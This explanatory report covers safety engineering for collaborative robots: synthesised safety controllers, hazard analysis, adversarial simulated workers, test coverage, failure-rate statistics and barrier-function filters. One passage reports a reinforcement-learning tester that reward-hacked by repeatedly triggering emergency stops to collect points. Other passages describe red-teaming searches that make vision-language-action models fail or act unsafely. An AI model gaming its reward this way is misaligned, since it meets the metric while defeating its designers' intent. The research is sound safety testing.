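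The universities of York and Sheffield looked for a better approach in CSI:Cobot, a project whose final report appeared in 2022. According to the project's University of York web page, *Confident Safety Integration for Cobots (CSI:Cobot)*, the team worked in its last phase with the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial robots in Britain, to bring its methods closer to industrial use. *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) describes the project's most fully worked example, a spot-welding cell. The researchers generated the cell's safety controller from a mathematical model instead of writing it by hand, and proved that it meets stated requirements.

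The arm in this cell follows written rules, so the cell does not directly test the claim about AI controllers. But such a safety controller could also monitor a learned controller, and because it comes with a proof, the limits of its protection can be stated quite precisely.

### The cell and its hazards

The original cell is in a British factory, and the researchers built a replica in Sheffield. An operator puts a workpiece into the left-hand holder on a workbench. A robot arm fetches it, takes it to a spot welder and puts the finished piece into the right-hand holder. A light barrier across the bench detects anyone reaching over it, and a laser scanner with a rotating beam measures how close a person inside the cell is to the welder.

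The hazard table gives each hazard a mitigation, taken mostly from the modes of ISO/TS 15066, and a condition for going back to work:

| Hazard | Mitigation | Work resumes when |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and arm use the bench at the same time | The arm makes a monitored stop | The operator has left the bench |
| Operator is at the bench while the arm is away | The arm limits its power and force if it brings a workpiece | The operator has left the bench |
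| Operator is in the cell while the arm or welder is active | The welder switches off, the arm monitors speed and separation, and a signal tells the operator to leave | The operator has left the cell |
| Operator is close to the welding spot while arm and welder are working | The welder switches off and the arm makes a monitored stop | The operator has left and the cell has gone through a reset |

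Restarting a machine is dangerous in itself, so the controller first checks that the sensor no longer detects the hazard and that the underlying cause has gone. For example, an operator who steps back from the welder but stays in the cell is no longer close to the welding spot. The welder still stays off because the underlying cause, a person inside the cell, remains.

### Unsafe control actions and joint action

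The project also used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards. The analyst first draws the cell as a hierarchy of controllers, with commands going down to the arm and welder and feedback coming up. For each command, the analyst then asks when it would be unsafe to give it, omit it, give it too early, too late or out of order, or stop it too soon or too late.

If the controller fails to switch off the welder as the operator approaches, or does so too late, the operator could be burned. The danger of ending the switch-off command too soon is easier to overlook. If the arm briefly hides the operator from the scanner, the controller may register the cell as empty and restart the welder with the operator still beside it, even though every component has worked as designed. The analyst would turn this into a requirement, for instance that the scanner must detect nobody in the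 cell for several seconds before the welder restarts.

The University of York advises analysts to treat the operator as part of the control structure too, because this shows what training operators need and what feedback must pass between them and the robot. Adriaensen, Costantino and colleagues took this further in *Teaming with industrial cobots* (2022), comparing three methods that analyse people and machines as one system. Their test case is a robot arm on a driverless platform that carries a heavy drill. The operator guides the drill by two handles, with the platform behind them. The platform drives freely between jobs, stays locked while the arm picks something up, and follows the operator sideways during drilling. Its behaviour depends on a mode switch, whether both of the operator's hands are on the handles, and whether the drill is armed.

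The first method, STAMP, is the theory behind STPA and produces the hierarchy of commands and feedback. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) breaks the work down into functions, with no hierarchy, and links each function's output to others that need it as an input, precondition, resource, control or time signal. Analysts can then trace how ordinary variation in one function spreads. Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) draws networks of tasks, information and agents (human or technical) and measures how central each element is.

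All three methods led to the same weak point, mode management. In the 23-function FRAM model, gripping the handles steers the arm but also helps set the platform's mode, and its effects reach every group of functions. In the EAST network, mode management has five outgoing links, while no other task has more than two. An operator who shifts their grip could therefore unknowingly change how the machine behind them moves, even though nothing has failed. An analysis that checks components for faults would probably miss this.

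The evidence is thin, however. The researchers built the scenario from a press release and a video, and one team applied all three methods, so the agreement between the methods counts for less than if independent teams had applied them. Still, the practical advice to make the current mode obvious and train operators in what changes it seems right. It also applies to the welding cell, where reaching through a light barrier changes what the arm is allowed to do.

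These methods can uncover behaviour that emerges when the listed functions interact, but they depend on the list, and people from other professions may think of different functions. The University of Toronto's *CSI Cobot (Confident Safety Integration for Collaborative Robots)*, an entry in a collection of cases for writing rules for robots, records that two technical specialists worked on the project's rules with two specialists in moral psychology, one of whom also had expertise in law.

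### From the hazard table to a model

Gleirscher and colleagues describe the welding cell as a Markov decision process, a model that gives the possible actions in each state and the probabilities of the states that may follow each action. A state records where the operator and the arm are, what the arm and the welder are doing, what the scanner reports and which safety mode is on. The team kept the model small by making it coarse. The operator can be in front of the bench, reaching over it, in the cell or close to the welder, and the scanner reports only "far", "near" or "close".

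The safety mode determines which actions are allowed. For example, the arm may move to the bench in normal operation or with limited force, but not during a stop. The operator, arm and welder take turns, and the controller can intervene after each action. The model therefore assumes that the controller is fast enough to intervene between actions.

Each hazard starts inactive, becomes active when a sensor detects it, counts as mitigated once the controller has removed its cause, and becomes inactive again when work resumes. An accident can interrupt this cycle and is much more likely while the hazard is active.

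The team then added human error and faulty sensors. In the model, the operator wrongly enters the running cell in 10 per cent of cases, the scanner misses 5 per cent of entries, and a hazard at the welder that the controller misses or handles too late ends in an accident 20 per cent of the time. The simplest path through all three has a probability of

0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001

or one in a thousand for each opportunity to enter. A program called a probabilistic model checker adds up all such paths, including those on which the operator goes in repeatedly. Gleirscher and colleagues had to guess the probabilities, because they had no accident data for the process and the pandemic kept them out of the laboratory. They argue that the ranking of dangers matters more to their method than the exact figures. This is reasonable for choosing between controllers, but a claim that the risk is below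 some limit needs the figures themselves.

### Requirements, search and code

The engineers give the controller several possible responses to most hazards. When the operator is close to the welder, the controller can switch everything off, make a monitored stop with the arm and welder idle, or let the operator guide the arm by hand. The engineers estimate scores by hand for how much each response disrupts work, how much it annoys the operator and how much effort it takes. A policy fixes one choice for every state, which leaves only chance in the model, so the model checker can calculate how likely an accident is.

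The team wrote its requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, a notation for statements about what may happen over time. One requirement for each hazard is

A G (active → P>p [F mitigated])

"A G" means "in every state on every path", "F" means "at some later point" and "P>p" means "with a probability above p". So whenever the hazard is active, the controller must later mitigate it with a probability above p. A companion requirement replaces "mitigated" with "inactive", which rules out a controller that stops the cell for good. Other requirements are that the cell can finish its production cycle and that the probability of avoiding every accident exceeds a set value.

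To find a good policy, the team used EvoChecker, a tool that generates candidate controllers, keeps the best and varies them over many rounds. It looked for high productivity, little nuisance and low risk, and ruled out controllers that could leave the cell stuck. The search may miss the best controller, but the model checker calculates the figures for each candidate examined. If no candidate satisfies the constraints, EvoChecker relaxes them, so an engineer who doesn't notice could accept a controller that breaks a safety requirement.

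An earlier version of the search showed that its results depend heavily on what it rewards. The program chose the moves of the operator, the arm and the controller. When the team had it maximise productivity and the chance of finishing the tasks, nothing rewarded it for using the controller. In the largest model, the chance of escaping a hazardous state without an accident averaged 72 per cent, and from the worst state it was zero. In the improved version, the controller has its own turn, and the remaining choices of the operator and the arm are random.

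In the last step, the team's software automatically translates the chosen policy into rules that pair a state of the cell with a command, and writes them as program code.

### Safety against productivity

In the improved model, the controller cut the average chance of an accident from 13 to 3 per cent. The calculation starts from states in which a hazard is already present and weights rare and common states equally, so these figures are not accident rates for a working day. In the worst state, the chance of an accident was 37 per cent with or without the controller.

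Gleirscher and colleagues also compared different responses, using the earlier version of the model. Productivity and risk are in the team's own units:

| Operator and arm share the bench | Operator enters the cell | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit force | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Stop | Limit force | 46.26 | 49 |
| Stop | Monitor separation | 48.15 | 59 |
| Limit force | Limit force | 49.90 | 58 |
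| Limit force | Monitor separation | 51.42 | 68 |
| No safety controller | No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive controller makes the cell 39 per cent more productive than one that always stops. Compared with having no controller, it reduces risk by 77 per cent and productivity by a fifth. The zero in the first row is a score and does not mean that accidents are impossible.

The second row looks like the best trade-off. Limiting force at the bench, instead of stopping, gains 7.69 units of productivity for 9 units of risk, or about 0.85 per unit. Moving from there to the most productive controller gains another 6.67 units for 59 units of risk, or about 0.11 per unit. The fourth row is a worse choice than limiting force in both situations, which is more productive and slightly less risky.

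The controller's response to a person close to the welder made no difference to either score, presumably because nobody in the model can get there without first entering the cell, and the controller has already reacted by then.

### A second operator in the digital twin

With the laboratory closed, the team tested the generated code in a digital twin, a detailed simulation that exchanges the same signals with the controller as the physical cell. In each of 100 tests, a simulated operator reached across the bench and then walked to the welder, pausing for random lengths of time. The controller detected and mitigated the hazards every time, and all recorded runs satisfied the requirements the team checked. The tests covered every combination the team had set out to cover, such as the operator reaching across the bench during each of the arm's actions.

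The longest reaction took about 40 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop. At the walking and arm speeds of the earlier ISO 10218 example, this delay adds about 10 cm to the required separation. The extra distance is acceptable in most cells, provided the integrator includes it.

The researchers then added a second operator to violate an assumption of their model. While the first reached across the bench, the second walked into the cell. The controller dealt with the first but did not register the second as a hazard, and the welder stayed active right beside them.

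The cause was a simplification the team made to keep the model small. A single operator cannot be at the bench and the welder at once, so the engineers specified that one hazard excludes the other. The generated condition for "person close to the welder" therefore holds only if the bench hazard is inactive. The cell had a scanner to measure the second operator's distance, but the program did not use the reading. A crude controller that switched everything off whenever anyone entered would have protected the second operator.

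Gleirscher and colleagues reply that an extended risk assessment would normally identify the case of two operators, and that the case was not relevant to this process. Both points are fair, and removing the exclusion from the model would fix the fault. But until somebody thought of the second operator, the proof was valid, all the tests had passed and nothing in the evidence revealed the problem. The controller's refinement made things worse here, because a controller that responds differently to different situations depends on having the right list of them.

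Even complete testing of the code would not have helped. Gleirscher and Peleska (2021) show how to make such tests complete in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, a report on work in progress. The generator that turns the policy into code is very hard to verify, so they derive a second, simpler description of the same policy, a finite state machine that specifies the output and the next state for every input in every state. Because the number of states is finite, a finite set of input sequences is enough to reach each state, test the inputs there and identify the state that follows.

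Any faulty program fails at least one of these tests if it has the same number of states as the description and its conditions are correctly translated. Engineers can check both in the source code. To make sure that the test equipment doesn't hide errors, they also run it on deliberately damaged copies of the program. A program that passes all the tests behaves exactly like the policy. The tests don't check whether the model matches the real cell, and Gleirscher and Peleska assume that somebody has already validated the model. A program that faithfully reproduced the one-operator policy would pass every test and still ignore the second operator.

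### A mobile robot that can stop, slow down or detour

*Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) adapts the method to a robot arm on a wheeled base in an experimental workshop in Sheffield. The robot picks up a metal blank, loads it into a milling machine, takes the finished part to a tumbler that smooths it, and drives back to the start. The operator programs the milling machine, supervises the work at the tumbler and steps in if the robot fails to load it. The team identified hazards in three of the robot's journeys and in the work at the tumbler.

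If a hazard arises during a drive, the robot can respond in three ways:

| Response | Delay | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 0 |
| Take a detour | 15 | 1 |
| Slow down | 13 | 2 |

The controller may also mix the responses. If it stops with probability x₁, slows down with probability x₂ and takes a detour with probability x₃, the expected delay D and risk R are

D = 20x₁ + 13x₂ + 15x₃

R = 2x₂ + x₃

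Suppose it stops in 20 per cent of cases and slows down or takes a detour in 40 per cent each.

D = 4 + 5.2 + 6 = 15.2

R = 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2

This is a poor mixture, because a controller that never stops, takes a detour in 80 per cent of cases and slows down in 20 per cent has the same risk of 1.2 but a delay of only 14.6. The mixtures that no other mixture beats on both risk and delay form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front. For a single drive, the curve consists of two straight lines that meet at "always take a detour". Switching from stopping to taking a detour adds one unit of risk and saves 5 units of delay, while switching from a detour to slowing down adds another unit of risk and saves only 2. Mixing stops with slowing down is therefore never worthwhile when a detour is available.

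The team calculated delay and risk for the whole process under 456,976 combinations of probabilities, which took just under an hour, and kept the best. The workshop still has to choose a point on the curve by setting a limit on risk. It would probably also want a fixed response for each situation, because a robot that stops for people at random would be hard to defend in an assurance case.

Stefanakos and colleagues assumed the probabilities of hazards, although they suggest that cameras or wearable sensors could supply measured values. A wrong guess affects whether a mixture stays within a limit. If the workshop expects a hazard on one drive in ten, the better mixture above has an expected risk of 0.12 per drive, but if hazards actually arise on three drives in ten, the risk is 0.36. For a single drive, a wrong guess doesn't change which mixtures are best, because the probability of the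 hazard multiplies delay and risk alike.

The team tried one of the resulting controllers in a digital twin and published the log of a run. At 19:46:00, the operator arrived at the tumbler, where the robot was waiting. The safety controller requested a stop at 19:46:14, the robot was in its stopped mode a second later, and normal operation resumed at 19:46:37, after the operator had moved away. The robot was idle during the first 14 seconds, so the run shows the right sequence of events but not how quickly the controller would have stopped a moving robot.

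### What the proof takes for granted

The proof for the welding cell shows that the controller meets its requirements if the cell behaves like the model. It covers the hazards in the model, the four places where the operator can be, one trained operator without bad intentions, and sensors that fail as often as the team assumed. The requirement to respond in time refers to the sensor's signal, not to where the operator actually is, because a controller can respond only to its inputs. Gleirscher and colleagues acknowledge this.

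The premise about sensors is harder to defend for the mobile robot, whose controller uses a camera to locate the operator. The project trained neural networks to find people and robots in camera images. A model that treats such a network as a sensor would need to include how often the network misses a person who is entering, and that rate could be far higher in some conditions than in others.

If poor light made a detector in the welding cell miss half of all entries instead of 5 per cent, the probability of the accident path calculated above would rise from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. The misses would also cluster, occurring on every entry during a night shift, whereas a single average rate spreads them over all shifts.

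Suppose a learned controller moved the welding arm. If the arm swung across the bench for no apparent reason while the operator was reaching over it, the safety controller would still stop it, as a conventional safety function would. But the safety controller would miss some other unexpected actions. The model records which holder a workpiece is in but not its orientation, so the arm could leave a freshly welded piece with its hot end towards the operator without activating any hazard in the model.

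A less obvious weakness is that the safety controller relies on the software that runs the process to report what the arm and welder are doing. The light barrier and scanner only locate the operator. The condition for "person close to the welder" requires both a "close" reading from the scanner and a welding activity in progress. If a learned controller fired the welder while the process software was recording an exchange of workpieces, the condition could remain false and the welder would keep running. British regulators want developers to rule out this kind of dependence between AI and safety system. A sensor that measured the welder's current directly would remove it, at least for the welder.

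## Simulated people that search for accidents

The researchers who tested the welding cell's safety controller found that it ignored a second operator. They discovered this only because they thought to add one. A search program can try thousands of variations, including some that no engineer would think of. In *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021) placed a simulated worker in a model of a robot cell and let a search algorithm steer the worker towards dangerous contact. Engineers define only the harm, without listing functions, and the algorithm searches for any sequence of actions that leads to that harm.

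### Steering a worker towards contact

Let d be the distance between worker and robot, F the force that a collision would produce, and F_max the limit in ISO/TS 15066 for the body part concerned. A situation is unsafe if

d = 0 and F > F_max

Every 200 milliseconds the simulated worker performs one of 36 actions, each combining one of six walking movements with one of six upper-body postures. A sequence of eight actions lasts 1.6 seconds, and there are 36⁸ such sequences, about 2.8 trillion, which is too many to try them all. The program handles the worker's arms separately, checking at each step whether any arm position would let the worker touch the robot, including by reaching around or behind a fence.

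A sequence that ends in an unsafe situation earns a fixed reward. One that ends without an accident costs the search a penalty of 1/c, where c measures how dangerous the final situation was. If worker and robot are within 1.5 m of each other but not touching, then

c = (F/F_max) e^(−d)

with an upper limit of 1. Here F is the force that would arise if their nearest parts collided. If they are further apart, or a barrier fully separates them, c is 0.01. Suppose the robot is moving fast enough to exceed the force limit by 20 per cent. The penalty is then 3.4 at a distance of 1.4 m and 1.4 at half a metre, compared with 100 for a worker who stays well away. Near misses therefore guide the search before it has found a single accident.

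The algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, keeps a record of the situations it has reached and the actions it has tried in each. If it has tried few actions in a situation s relative to its number of visits, it tries a random one. Otherwise it repeats the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + w √(N(s)/N(s,a))

Q is the average result of the action so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the situation, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has used the action there, and w is a constant. The first term favours actions that have led to danger, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely used.

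### Six cells with deliberate flaws

People who had not worked on the method built six simulated cells, each with one safety flaw. Huck and colleagues ran the search ten times on each cell, with up to 320 sequences per run, and did the same with a simulated worker who chose actions at random.

| Flaw | Average sequences needed: search | Average sequences needed: random | Runs that missed it: search | Runs that missed it: random |
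|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed opening too close to the robot's path | 16 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor mat too narrow, so the worker can walk around it | 132 | 203 | 1 | 4 |
| Speed safe for arms and torso but not for the head | 83 | 116 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot still moving fast when the worker reaches through a light curtain | 15 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Scanner stops one robot while its neighbour keeps running | 69 | 174 | 0 | 2 |
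| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 25 | 71 | 0 | 0 |

The search missed a flaw in 1 of 60 runs, compared with 7 for the random worker. In its one failure, the search kept returning to a collision just below the force limit. The results varied so much from run to run that chance could explain the difference in speed in most of the individual cells. However, the search was faster in all six, which would be unlikely if it had no advantage.

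All six flaws are ordinary design mistakes, and the robots followed fixed programs. Huck and colleagues expect the method to be useful for neural networks too, because it needs no knowledge of how the robot's software works. But they assume that the robot always reacts the same way to the same actions. Some learned controllers include a random element, so a tester would have to repeat each sequence several times.

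### A trained tester that found a shortcut

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) later replaced the tree search with reinforcement learning. It tested a mobile robot designed to deliver parts in a car factory. The robot's controller receives the positions of the robot and the worker from ceiling cameras, predicts where the worker will go and plans around them. In some settings, a laser scanner also stopped the robot when something came too close. The tester was a simulated worker that chose its walking speed and turning rate at each step. A collision earned it 100 to 200 points, depending on the speeds, while being at a distance d from the moving robot earned e^(−d) points, which is less than 1.

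In the first version, the points accumulated over the whole sequence. The tester often learned to step in front of the robot, trigger an emergency stop, step away so that the robot restarted, and repeat. At half a metre from the moving robot, each time step earns 0.61 points. If later points count as much as earlier ones, 165 such steps earn as much as a slow collision, which would have ended the sequence. This is reward hacking, in which a learning program earns its reward in a way that its designers did not intend.

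The researchers then rewarded only the most dangerous moment of each sequence. They no longer saw reward hacking, and computing time fell by 19 to 61 per cent. With this reward, the tester found more collisions than the random walker in 24 of 27 comparisons, up from 19 with the accumulated reward. The random walker was a fair baseline because the team had programmed it to avoid walls.

The variety of the collisions hardly improved. The team sorted them into nine types by features such as direction and speed. The improved tester found more types than the random walker in four of nine settings, fewer in one and the same number in the other four. Finding the same accident repeatedly reveals only one hazard, so the improved tester was only slightly better at finding unlisted hazards.

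The shortcut is also an example of emergent behaviour. Nobody had specified it, and it broke no rule of the simulation. It stood out partly because it sometimes stalled the simulations completely, and a shortcut without that side effect could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### What coverage counts

When a search stops finding accidents, engineers need to know how much it has covered. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) proposed measuring the range of situations a robot has encountered in testing, but acknowledged that it is hard to justify confidence on this basis.

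CSI:Cobot applied the idea to a simplified simulation of its welding cell, with a presence sensor in place of the cage. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, broke situations down into yes-or-no components, such as "the arm is moving" and "somebody is in the cell". They then counted how many of the possible combinations of N components had occurred. For n components in total, the number of possible combinations is

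2^N × n! / (N! (n − N)!)

With 30 components, this gives 1,740 combinations for pairs and about 1.07 billion for all 30 together. A run in this study took about 18 seconds on a laptop, so at one combination per run, the pairs would take less than nine hours and the complete set about 600 years. Covering pairs or triples is therefore the practical choice, and a reasonable one if most accidents need only two or three conditions at once.

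The researchers gave six search methods 1,000 runs each. Five used a score based on the hazards and unsafe commands in each run, and one chose at random. Random choice covered 54.8 per cent of the pairs, and the others covered between 54.1 and 55.0 per cent. Every method triggered all the hazards and unsafe commands that the team monitored. Guiding the search with situation-based measures therefore brought no clear benefit, but the test was easy because hazards were so common in the cell that any method would find them.

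The runs exposed gaps in the team's hazard analysis. In some runs, the operator collided with a stationary arm, although the researchers had expected an unsafe command to precede every hazard. The analysis included no unsafe command for this because its model of the cell had no controller for the operator's movements. The runs also showed that the arm could reach out of the cell and hit the operator, and that it could hit an operator at the bench without leaving the cell.

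No method could reach full coverage, partly because some combinations are impossible. One component records whether the operator is at the bench and another whether the operator is at the welder, and Lesage and Alexander note that one person cannot be at both. The same assumption of a single operator caused the cell's safety controller to ignore the second operator. If engineers had already ruled out the combination as impossible, they would not find this mistake from a coverage figure.

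Test coverage does not reveal a factor that engineers never chose to vary. If they vary the position of the worker's hand but not the gloves, they can test every combination of their chosen factors with the worker always in the same gloves. More runs or a better search would not help, because the program never changes the gloves. The University of York's *2.7 Using simulation*, a guidance page for collaborative robots, therefore addresses how to provide for situations outside the tested scope as well as coverage.

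### Questioning the model

Engineers can look for missing factors by systematically questioning their model of the task. *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a model that lists the states of a task and the robot's possible actions. First, a simple chatbot lists every change of state that the model allows. It then asks whether each action's preconditions can be met and whether the action will have the expected effect. At the steel bench, for example, "release the plate" assumes that the worker is holding it. Finally, the chatbot asks open questions, such as whether independent sources describe failures in this field. In the study, ChatGPT answered by proposing new states and actions, and one of the researchers narrowed its proposals down to a few changes each time.

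The team repeated this process for eight settings, from a lunar habitat to household cleaning. A standard planning program then used the resulting models to solve 350 of 400 tasks that included failures drawn from outside documents. Physical robots dealt correctly with the hazard in 10 of 12 trials. The two errors came from a colour detector that missed hazards in some lighting, a problem that better questions about the task would not have fixed.

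In the one setting the team studied for longer, the answers began to repeat after about six rounds. This may mean that the model was good enough, or only that ChatGPT had no new suggestions. Sheetz and colleagues acknowledge that the process does not solve the problem of "unknown unknowns". It can add a factor such as gloves, which a search over a fixed list cannot, but only if the language model or the researcher suggests it.

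### Searching for failures of learned controllers

He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, turned simulated people against a learned controller. A robot arm scratches an itch on a seated person's arm, and only the person knows where the itch is. The controller had learned the task by reinforcement learning with a simulated person and succeeded almost every time. The researchers then trained new simulated people to maximise

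−R − λD

R is the reward that the person and the robot share for doing the task well. D measures how far the new simulated person's movements depart from the original's, and λ sets the weight given to D. If λ is zero, the new person moves in whatever way ruins the task, and if λ is very large, the new person moves much like the original.

Between these extremes, the search found many fairly natural movements that still made the robot fail. Eight newcomers then tried the robot in virtual reality, as did one of the researchers, who was trying to make it fail. The search found worse failures than any of them had produced with equally natural movements. The researcher did find that simply extending an arm sent one of the controllers into an unstable rotation. Nobody had specified this behaviour, and it appeared before any real person was within the robot's reach. When the team added the failures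 from the search to the training, a measure of the controller's overall vulnerability fell from 0.63 to 0.47, and the controller remained as successful in normal use.

Researchers have since applied similar searches to vision-language-action models. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied 25 properties of a scene, including the positions of objects, camera and lamp. Three models completed 96 to 98 per cent of the standard tasks, but only 28 to 77 per cent in the scenes that the searches produced. The researchers kept only scenes in which a model had failed at least once, so these figures do not show how often the models would fail in ordinary use.

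A search that only maximised failures produced results clustered around a few scenes. Zhao and colleagues therefore also rewarded scenes that produced unfamiliar activity inside the model, which gave more varied results. Retraining one model on its successful runs in such scenes raised its success rate in similar scenes from 38 to 82 per cent, but lowered it on the standard tasks by nearly three percentage points. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched for unsafe acts, not just failed tasks. It moved a single hazardous object around a scene until the model did something unsafe. Its average success rate in causing unsafe acts ranged from 65 to 95.5 per cent across six models.

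Unlike these two studies, *HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) put people in the scenes, although its animated people follow scripts and do not search for accidents. In 37 tasks, a person might hand over an object, do part of the job, pick up something the robot needs, or work nearby. Four learned controllers collided with the person in between 10 and 21 per cent of episodes. The most successful one completed 19 per cent of the tasks and had a collision in 21 per cent of episodes, while another completed 10 per cent and had a collision in 10 per cent. A conventional planner that was given the person's position and intentions completed 99 per cent without any collision, so the tasks could be done safely. A similar planner without that information had collisions in 30 per cent, more than any of the learned controllers. Collisions therefore depend at least as much on the information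 a controller has about the person as on whether it was trained.

### How real the contact and the people are

A search can find only events that the simulation reproduces and the reward counts as accidents. Huck and colleagues estimate collision force from the robot's speed, whatever its direction, so they also count contacts in which the robot is moving away from the worker. An engineer has to replay each case and decide whether it is realistic. Lesage and Alexander count any contact as a collision, however gentle, and their simulated operator stands still throughout a run. These simplifications mostly produce false alarms, which take up time but are harmless.

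The search can also miss dangerous contacts, which is a more serious error than a false alarm. The 2021 study uses the force estimate from ISO/TS 15066, which assumes that a hand can always recoil. For an arm with an effective mass of 15 kg that hits a hand at 0.3 m/s, the estimate is 62 N, but if the hand were trapped against a vice, the force would be about 318 N, more than twice the limit. The search would record this contact as safe and look elsewhere. It would also ignore the danger of an arm moving a plate towards a person sharp edge first, because the reward has no term for cuts.

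Simulated people must move strangely enough to reveal rare accidents, but not so strangely that engineers are left with many accidents that will never happen. He et al. set this balance explicitly with λ, but their measure of what is natural comes from another simulated person. The measure also applies to single moments rather than whole movements, so a simulated person with very odd timing could pass. Real workers also change over months, and may come to rely on a robot that has always stopped for them. *HRIBench* (2026) represents human behaviour as a distribution instead of a single script, which adds variety but not necessarily this kind of adaptation.

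In a small physical experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that the benefits of simulated practice carried over unevenly to a real robot arm. An arm that had trained without people completed 40 per cent of its trials when alone, 13 per cent when a person did part of the job and none when a person interrupted it. After simulated practice with people, it completed 33 per cent of the trials in which a person did part of the job, but still failed every trial with an interruption. The researchers did not measure how close the arm came to the person, so the experiment provides no evidence about safety.

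### Three million hours without a failure

Searches find accidents but do not show how often they would happen. For that, engineers need tests that resemble actual use. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below λ, this probability must be at most 0.05. So

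T = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one per million hours, T is about three million hours. A cell that runs 2,000 hours a year would need 1,500 years, and 1,000 cells would need 18 months. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

One per million hours is the upper bound of performance level d, but the comparison is only illustrative because performance levels rate safety functions, not whole motion controllers. A controller that often moves unexpectedly may be acceptable if a safety function reliably stops it. Learned controllers on their own are far above this rate. Even if each HARP-Bench episode counted as a full hour of work, a collision in one episode out of ten would be 100,000 times this rate.

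A hundred computers, each simulating ten times faster than real time, could simulate three million hours in 125 days. But the true failure rate also includes failures from causes that the simulation lacks. Failure-free simulated hours, however many, put an upper bound only on the rate of failures from causes that the simulation reproduces.

Stress testing takes less time because it skips the uneventful hours. Suppose the arm can hurt somebody only when a hand enters its path, which happens once in 100 hours, and it then fails to avoid the hand with probability p. The rate of dangerous failures is 0.01p per hour, so p must be below one in 10,000 to keep the rate below one per million hours. About 30,000 tests without a failure would show this, and at one test a minute they would take 500 hours. This method works only if we know how often hands enter the path, the tests use the same mix of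 reaches as occurs in practice, and nobody can get hurt in another way, such as by a plate falling on their foot.

An adversarial search doesn't satisfy the second condition, because it deliberately picks the worst reaches. Engineers can correct for this with importance sampling, which weights each result by the movement's real probability divided by its probability in the test. If workers duck under the arm in one real cycle out of 1,000 but in half of the simulated ones, each resulting accident counts as 1/500 of an accident. Engineers can't apply this correction to a movement that nobody has observed, because they don't know its real probability.

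Earlier evidence can also count. Two million failure-free hours with a previous version of the controller would reduce the hours still needed to one million, provided the new version is at least as safe, but retraining puts that in doubt. Evidence about a separate safety function is often more useful. If the function stops 99 out of 100 of the controller's dangerous movements, whatever their cause, testing only has to show that the controller makes fewer than one dangerous movement per 10,000 hours. That takes 30,000 hours, or 15 cells running for a year.

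All these calculations depend on the test detecting failures. If an arm offered the plate sharp edge first every day for three million hours, a test that measured only distances and forces would still report no failures.

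## Safety filters around learned controllers

A safety filter is software between a controller and the robot's motors. It checks each command and changes any that would break a stated limit, so engineers have less need to find every dangerous movement before installation. The check depends only on the command, the robot's movement and the positions of nearby people, so engineers can use a filter with either a hand-written or a learned controller. If the filter worked perfectly, the robot would stay within the limits whatever command a learned controller gave.

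### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the state x, which includes the positions and speeds of robot and person. It is positive while the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. When h is large it may fall quickly, but the closer it gets to zero, the more slowly it has to fall. At the fastest permitted rate,

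h(t) = h(0) e^(−αt)

which approaches zero without reaching it. A state that starts out safe therefore stays safe, provided the filter can always find a command that meets the condition.

Suppose a robot and a person face each other along a line, the minimum distance is 0.5 m and α is 2 per second. At a distance d, h = d − 0.5. If the distance shrinks at a speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and the condition becomes

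v ≤ 2(d − 0.5)

The closing speed may be 0.6 m/s at 0.8 m, but only 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m.

The filter changes the commanded motion as little as possible. If the controller asks for a speed v_c, the filter solves

minimise (v − v_c)² subject to v ≤ 2(d − 0.5)

At 0.8 m, the filter leaves a command of 0.4 m/s unchanged and reduces a command of 1.0 m/s to 0.6 m/s. For an arm with six joints, the filter chooses six joint accelerations at once, with one condition for each pair of points on the robot and the person.

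Now let the person walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. This speed counts towards the closing speed, so the robot's own speed v_r must satisfy

v_r + 1.6 ≤ 2(d − 0.5)

At 0.8 m this gives v_r ≤ −1.0, so the robot has to back away at 1.0 m/s or more. It can stand still only if the person is more than 1.3 m away. A robot with a wall behind it cannot back away to meet the condition, and a second person can also make it impossible. If somebody stands 0.6 m behind the robot, it may move towards them at no more than 0.2 m/s, but it has to retreat from the person in front at 1.0 m/s or more.

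The example also assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. At 1.5 m from the person, the condition permits a speed of 2 m/s. An arm that takes 0.15 s to react and then brakes at 2.5 m/s² would travel 0.30 + 0.80 = 1.10 m before it stopped, which leaves 0.40 m even if the person stands still. A practical barrier function therefore has to include the braking distance.

### ISO 10218 limits inside the controller

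Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, built such a function from the standard's rules for speed and separation monitoring:

h = d_min − C

C is the minimum distance, set to 0.25 m. The other term, d_min, is the smallest distance that would occur if the robot began to stop now. The program predicts d_min 500 times a second, assuming that the robot keeps its speed for 0.15 s and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the person's acceleration stays at its measured value.

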